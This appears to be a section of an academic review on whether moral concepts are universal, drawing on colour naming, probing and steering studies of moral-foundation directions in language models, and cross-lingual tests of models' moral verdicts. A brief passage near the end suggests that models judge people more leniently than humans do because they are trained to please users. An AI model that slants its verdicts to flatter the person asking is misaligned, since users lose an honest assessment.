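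Chaabouni and colleagues gave their networks each colour as a position in CIELAB, a space designed so that the distance between nearby colours matches how different they look to people. The networks therefore did not have to discover which colours look alike. The experiment shows that learners who share human colour perception can arrive at human-like names without human brains. A learner with a bee's eyes, which detect ultraviolet light, might divide colours just as efficiently but end up with different categories.

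### What would play the part of colour space

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) observe in a companion paper, *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, that the space of meanings is the only part of their method specific to colour. Researchers have also applied the method beyond perception. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), systems of personal pronouns and grammatical markers of number and tense also lie near the best trade-off, and *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) applies the method to words for relatives. For kinship, a family tree specifies how two relatives are connected, whatever words a language has for them. To study moral concepts in this way, researchers would need a comparable map of acts, with distances that do not depend on the moral words they want to explain.

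Learners might converge on a map that groups acts by their physical consequences. In any culture, this map would place a stabbing near a beating, but it would also place a widow eating fish near anyone else eating dinner, even where people consider it wrong for her to eat fish. Learners might instead place two acts further apart the worse the consequences of confusing them. Someone who mistakes a loan for a gift will misjudge what he owes, so the two should be far apart. This fits the theory of morality as cooperation, but the consequences of a mistake depend on local customs. Among the Au and Gnau, a large gift seems to be a kind of loan, so the map would differ between cultures.

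Researchers could also ask people directly which acts are alike. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study of 4.7 million judgments, some by people and some from AI models, about which object in a set was the odd one out. Each group's judgments yielded a space of 66 dimensions. Researchers could do the same with acts in Bhubaneswar, Ulan Bator and Los Angeles, extending the pile sorting that anthropologists already use. Similar dimensions in all three places would be the best evidence yet for constrained variation. However, people may judge two acts alike only because they already have a concept, such as *hasham*, that covers both.

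Until researchers have such a map, the comparison with colour remains an analogy. They have no agreed measure of accuracy, so they cannot say whether a community's moral vocabulary is close to the best trade-off.

### Predictions for learners, and the case of *qeirat*

Suppose researchers train one system only on writing from Iran and another only on writing from the United States, with no translations from elsewhere. If harm belongs to a universal core, both systems should form a category of harm with much the same boundaries, and researchers should be able to match the two without being told which words correspond. If *qeirat* is culture-specific, only the Iranian system should learn it. A third system trained on both sets of writing would also learn it, and would learn who uses it.

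Constrained variation predicts that the American system already has the dimensions that *qeirat* combines. The system should then need only a few Iranian examples to classify new cases as Iranians do. If it needed as many examples as it would to learn an arbitrary list of acts, it probably lacked the dimensions. Experimenters would have to fix the number of examples in advance.

None of the hypotheses predicts that a local concept will be hard to learn. The offside rule in football is very local, but a system trained on enough match reports can learn it. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023) found that GPT-4 named colours differently in English and Russian, as people do, with distinct Russian categories for lighter and darker blues. The amount of training data matters more than how local a concept is. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025)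 reports that models match human names well for typical colours but diverge for others, and that their training strongly favours English and Chinese. A model could learn a concept poorly even if many communities share it, if few of them write much online.

Natural latents help to explain why local concepts are learnable. If Iranians use *qeirat* consistently and are divided into two large groups, either group's judgments would reveal the concept. It could therefore be a natural latent when each group's judgments are treated as one observation, but not if the second observation came from Americans who never use it. Whether a concept is natural thus depends on which observations are chosen. If a system applies *qeirat* correctly, its data contained a consistent pattern, which could be local or universal. Large language models also learn from overlapping text, so two of them may classify the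 same acts as *qeirat* simply because they were trained on the same pages.

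## What language models have learned about moral concepts

Models may agree about *qeirat* only because they learned from the same pages, and the same may be true when they agree about harm or fairness. Researchers have looked for moral concepts in the numbers a model computes while it processes a sentence and in the judgments it gives when the same dilemma appears in different languages. Most have used the categories of moral foundations theory.

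### Probes and steering

Each layer of a language model represents a piece of text as a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand of them. A linear probe tests whether the activations contain a particular distinction. A researcher might collect activations for 200 sentences about cruelty and 200 about bad manners, then look for a weighted sum of the numbers that is high for cruelty and low for bad manners. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. If the sum also separates new sentences about cruelty from new ones about bad manners, the activations contain the distinction.

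The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract the average for one group of sentences from the average for another. Suppose a layer represents each sentence with only two numbers, and sentences about cruelty average (3, 1) while sentences about manners average (1, 1). The difference is (2, 0), which gives the direction (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. A new sentence at (2.5, 4) scores 2.5 along this direction, closer to the cruelty average of 3 than to the manners average of 1.

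A model may contain a distinction without using it. In a steering test, the researcher changes the activations while the model is answering a question:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where h is the original activation, v is the direction and α is the strength of the push. If a positive α makes the model's answers more concerned with cruelty and a negative α makes them less so, the direction affects what the model writes.

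### Five directions in fourteen models

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to 14 models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Seven were base models, which have learned only to predict text, and the others were the same seven after post-training, when developers teach a model to follow instructions. For each of five foundations, the researchers computed a direction from about 200 one-sentence scenarios, then tested it on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation.

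In all seven base models, posts about each foundation tended to score higher on that foundation's direction than non-moral posts did, so the distinctions arise before post-training. But the separation was modest, even for authority, where it was clearest. In the median base model, a random post about authority outscored a random non-moral post only about 61% of the time. For loyalty, the figure was 56%, where guessing would give 50%. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because they come from the layer that separated the posts best.

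The steering results were stronger. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, adding the direction steadily raised the model's score for that foundation on the MFQ-2, the newer moral foundations questionnaire, and subtracting it lowered the score. The directions came from short scenarios, so they evidently affect answers to questions quite different from those scenarios.

Yu and colleagues interpret the separate directions as support for the theory's pluralism, against accounts such as Kurt Gray's that reduce morality to perceived harm. However, Gray's theory does not predict that a language model represents all moral sentences alike. A sentence about a man who beats his dog and one about a man who urinates on a grave contain different words, and a system that predicts words must distinguish them. People could still condemn both acts because they perceive a victim. A more relevant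 test would be whether one direction for perceived harm predicts condemnation across all five foundations.

The distances between the foundations also make the models look less pluralistic. Loyalty and authority nearly coincided in all 14 models. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of them, and sanctity (another name for purity) was far from all the other foundations in 12. The foundations therefore form roughly three groups: care, sanctity, and the other three together. Yu and colleagues suspect that training draws those three together by rewarding compliance, and they caution that the distances do not directly test how human morality is organized.

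### Related directions in the OLMo models

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured the angles between such directions in three base models from the OLMo family. The study used an older list of six foundations, which includes liberty. Each foundation had 40 pairs of sentences, and each pair matched a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length and topic. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In the smallest model, the average cosine between foundations was 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. The average between six non-moral concepts, such as tense and sentiment, was 0.013, almost exactly a right angle.

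The foundation directions are therefore distinct, but they share something that the non-moral directions lack. It might be moral relevance, or it might only be that moral sentences tend to be emotional, a possibility that Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges is untested. Gray might suggest that it is perceived harm. Researchers could test whether emotion explains it by building directions for several kinds of emotional but morally neutral sentences, such as sentences about grief or stage fright, and checking whether those directions have as much in common as the foundation directions do.

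The average cosine between foundations in the smallest model was 0.06 before training, rose to 0.34 within 5,000 steps, and fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000. The model thus learned something common to moral sentences early in training, and its representations of the foundations then became slightly less similar.

Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of moral foundations theory's division into individualizing foundations (care, fairness and liberty) and binding ones (loyalty, authority and sanctity), but the test was too weak to rule the division out. Six foundations can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so the theory's grouping had a one in ten chance of fitting best by luck. Even a best fit would therefore have missed the usual standard of one in twenty. In the smallest model, the theory's grouping never ranked higher than fourth.

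Care and sanctity appeared together most consistently, although the theory puts them in different groups. But in most of the models that Yu and colleagues tested, sanctity was far from every other foundation, including care. The two studies used different models, sentences and measures of distance, so it is hard to know which difference explains the conflicting results. Until researchers find an arrangement of the foundations that stays the same across such changes, the closeness of two foundations in a model is poor evidence that they are closely related in human morality.

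The OLMo study also bears on the idea that a complex moral concept is a "molecule" made of simpler ones, as Alfano and colleagues proposed for filial piety (*xiao*). Reblitz-Richardson wrote probes for dilemmas in which two foundations conflict, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. In the smallest model, the two relevant foundations accounted for about 12% of a dilemma's direction on average, compared with 4% for unrelated pairs. The components were detectable, but most of the direction reflected something else, perhaps the storytelling style of the dilemmas. Researchers could use the same method to measure how much of a direction for *xiao* comes from family and deference.

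### Why a theory's labels cannot confirm its categories

A probe trained on a theory's labels can show whether a model's activations distinguish the theory's categories, but not whether those categories are the right ones, because probes can find many others just as easily. Reblitz-Richardson's probes for tense and topic reached perfect accuracy too. A probe could probably also separate sentences about shoplifting from sentences about burglary, but that wouldn't mean each has its own moral foundation.

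The OLMo study's small samples add to the problem. Each foundation probe had 2,049 adjustable numbers and only 64 training sentences. A probe like that can usually fit its training sentences even if the labels are random, so only its accuracy on new sentences is informative. Each foundation had 16 new sentences, and a perfect score on 16 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79%.

Reblitz-Richardson also removed the labels and let standard clustering programs group the activations for moral sentences. The overlap with the foundations never exceeded 0.032, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, so someone who didn't know the theory would not have discovered it from these clusters. The model might still represent the foundations, since its activations may cluster by topic or style instead. But of the tests in these studies, this one is the most like pile sorting, and its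 result does not favour the theory.

Researchers could learn more by comparing rival schemes on the same acts. They could train probes for the moral foundations, Curry's seven kinds of cooperation, Shweder's three ethics and an arbitrary grouping. They could then test which set of probes best predicts something that none of the schemes was designed to fit, such as which acts people in Bhubaneswar or Ulan Bator group together.

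### English categories in other languages

*Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) was the first large study of value concepts across languages, though it began from English. It tested for seven concepts, including fairness, truthfulness and harmfulness, in 16 languages. For every language in a model's training data, directions could distinguish positive from negative examples at least 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The lowest figure came from the smallest model on Chichewa, an African language that made up 0.00007% of its training data.

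The researchers translated all the examples from English, so their Chichewa sentences test whether a model can recognize an English category in Chichewa words. They cannot show how Chichewa speakers categorize conduct. Xu and colleagues deliberately left cultural differences for later research.

More recent work on translation has the same limitation. In *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation*, Skórski (2026) used a language model to translate into Polish about 50,000 English Reddit and Twitter posts that people had already labelled by moral foundation. Classifiers trained on the Polish versions detected the foundations almost as well as classifiers trained on the originals. Their scores typically differed by 0.01 to 0.02 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

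The Polish translations are useful to anyone who wants to apply moral foundations theory to Polish text, and they show that Polish sentences can convey the distinctions that English-reading annotators made. However, no Polish annotators labelled the translations from scratch. Such annotators might have used the same labels differently or preferred their own categories.

Such a study can easily miss a lexical gap, where one language has a word for a concept and another does not, because a translator always produces some sentence. To detect gaps, researchers would have to start from the other language. They could ask Iranians to label Persian posts that involve *qeirat*, translate the posts into English and train one classifier on each version. If the English classifier did much worse, the translation would have lost whatever marks the concept. If it did equally well, English would be able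 to describe the cases without a single word for the concept, just as it can describe the day after tomorrow.

### Judgments that change with the language

People who share a moral concept can still reach different verdicts with it, so when a model's answer changes, researchers also need to know whether the concept changed or only how it was applied. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave 13 open-weight models moral dilemmas in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. For one set of dilemmas, people had supplied answers separately in each language, so translation could not explain differences between the languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' agreement with the majority answer was 0.75 in English, between 0.57 and 0.63 in Russian, Chinese and Spanish, 0.47 in Arabic and only 0.32 in Hindi.

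The models' explanations seemed to differ less across languages than their verdicts did. Farid and colleagues used a second model to score explanations from one of the 13, Qwen-3.5-27B, on ten ethical frameworks. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences, had the largest share in every language except Hindi, where reasoning about duty came first. The 13 models' choices had little connection to local values. When the researchers compared these choices with the MFQ-2 scores of the people who had answered the dilemmas, the care foundation did not significantly predict the models' choices in any language, and no foundation did in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi.

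Farid and colleagues conclude that changing the language changes a model's moral judgments, but that the underlying moral ideas are not specific to one language. The evidence for shared reasoning is thin, because it comes from one model and uses categories from academic ethics. An expert checked only 40 explanations, in English and Hindi. The low Hindi score may also reflect poor comprehension rather than different values. Qwen's Hindi explanations were unusually short, and a model that misunderstands a story will disagree with Hindi speakers whatever moral concepts it has learned.

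Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, separated the language of a dilemma from the language in which the model reasons, since the two usually change together. They tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Ernie, in all four combinations of English and Chinese. The dilemmas came from a Reddit forum and a Chinese collection, and each asks whether someone behaved badly. In one, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend until she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese.

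For the Reddit dilemmas, changing the language of reasoning shifted the share of people a model condemned by an average of 7.2 percentage points, while changing the language of the dilemma shifted it by 3.5. The figures for the Chinese collection were similar. Most models were more lenient when everything was in Chinese. Part of the effect may be role-play, because the instructions told the model it was a native speaker of the language. When Li and colleagues asked for answers in Chinese that applied English moral standards, the effect shrank but did not disappear.

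They then estimated how much each foundation influenced the verdicts. The foundations ranked in much the same order in all four combinations, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 means an identical order. Verdicts were usually more lenient when a model reasoned in Chinese. These results fit a shared set of concepts with different thresholds for condemnation. But the researchers had scored the stories on a fixed list of foundations, so they could not have detected any consideration missing from it.

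They did find a reason to divide the authority foundation. Separating authority within the family, which they connected with *xiao*, from institutional authority consistently improved their predictions. The improvement may partly reflect subject matter, since the Reddit dilemmas are mostly about families and the Chinese ones mostly about institutions. Even so, authority may cover two concerns, as fairness did.

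Few of these results come from the most capable models. Probing and steering require access to a model's activations, which companies generally do not provide for their commercial systems. The probing studies used models with at most 70 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues tested commercial models from 2025 that have since been followed by stronger ones. A model with better Hindi might match Hindi speakers much more closely, so the large advantage for English in particular may already be out of date.

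### Three explanations of the agreement

Models from Western and Chinese developers have directions for the same five foundations, and their priorities change little between English and Chinese. The models may agree because morality has a universal core, which a system could learn from people's writing in any language. They may also agree because they all learned from a great deal of English, or because their developers gave them similar post-training.

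The universal core remains possible, but these studies hardly test it. All the models were trained on English text, and the researchers looked for categories that American psychologists had defined. Yu and colleagues also used English scenarios and posts for every model, including the Chinese ones, so they may have found only that all the models learned distinctions made in English.

English-heavy training would explain why models match people best in English, even when the models are compared with each community's own answers. To look for evidence of this, Farid and colleagues searched the public training data of OLMo-2-32B for exact phrases from the model's answers. Only about 3% of the text in its English answers appeared word for word in the matching documents, so the model was not simply copying. For its Chinese answers, about 89% of the matching web pages were in Chinese. They conclude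 that models can arrive at similar moral reasoning from different training texts.

The search does not establish that conclusion. A Chinese phrase can hardly match an English page, so most of the matches were bound to be Chinese. The model could have learned to weigh consequences mainly from English pages and then expressed the idea in Chinese, and the search would still have found a Chinese source. Farid and colleagues themselves warn that a match does not show which documents caused a judgment. English-heavy training remains a plausible explanation.

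Post-training cannot explain why the five directions exist, because base models already have them. It strengthened care in one Llama model but weakened all five foundations in a Qwen model. It may still explain some of the agreement among models' verdicts. Of the 13 models that Li and colleagues tested in English, 12 condemned fewer people than human judges did in the Reddit dilemmas, and all 13 did so in the Chinese ones. On average, models condemned 40% of people in the Reddit dilemmas and 30% in the Chinese ones, while human judges condemned 54% and 50%.

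The models might agree in being more lenient than people because they are trained to please users, and the person asking for a verdict is also the person being judged. A universal human morality would not explain this shared leniency. The size of the gap is uncertain because the human figures come from Reddit commenters and a modified Chinese dataset. Still, the leniency is a reason not to infer a universal core whenever independently developed models agree.

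### Training models on one language each

Researchers could separate the three explanations by training base models from scratch, each on text in a single language. The models should have the same design and amount of training text, and the researchers should remove translations from that text as far as possible. They would then make two further versions of each model, one with added English text and one with standard post-training. The table shows what each explanation predicts about the models' moral categories.

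| Main source of the agreement | One language only | With added English text | With identical post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal core | Already similar | Little change | Little change |
| English-heavy data | Different | More similar | Little change |
| Similar post-training | Different | Little change | More similar |

Researchers would also need two models for each language, trained on separate halves of its text. Even models trained on similar text will differ somewhat, so a difference between the Persian and English models would be meaningful only if it were larger than the differences between models of the same language. People in each community should write and sort the test cases themselves. A category that could be recovered from every corpus separately would come closer to the strict redundancy that natural latents require than one found only in mixed data.

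Xu and colleagues ran a partial version of this experiment. They compared one model family trained mostly on English, one trained mainly on Chinese and English, and one trained on a more balanced mixture of languages. In the English-dominated family, the directions for concepts in English differed from those in other languages. Because the examples were translations of the same sentences, this difference probably reflects how much text in each language the models were trained on, rather than what speakers of those languages value. The three families also differed in design and post-training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of language.

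Many languages may have too little text for the full experiment. Small models might be enough for some questions, since the part the foundation directions share appeared early in the training of a model with about one billion parameters. But even a large corpus in one language does not represent one culture. A Spanish corpus would combine writers from Spain and Peru, and it would contain far more text by educated people than by farmers who rarely write online.

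If the single-language models did agree, neither English in their training data nor post-training could easily explain it. But Persian and English writers have read each other's books and shared religious traditions for centuries, so Galton's problem would remain.
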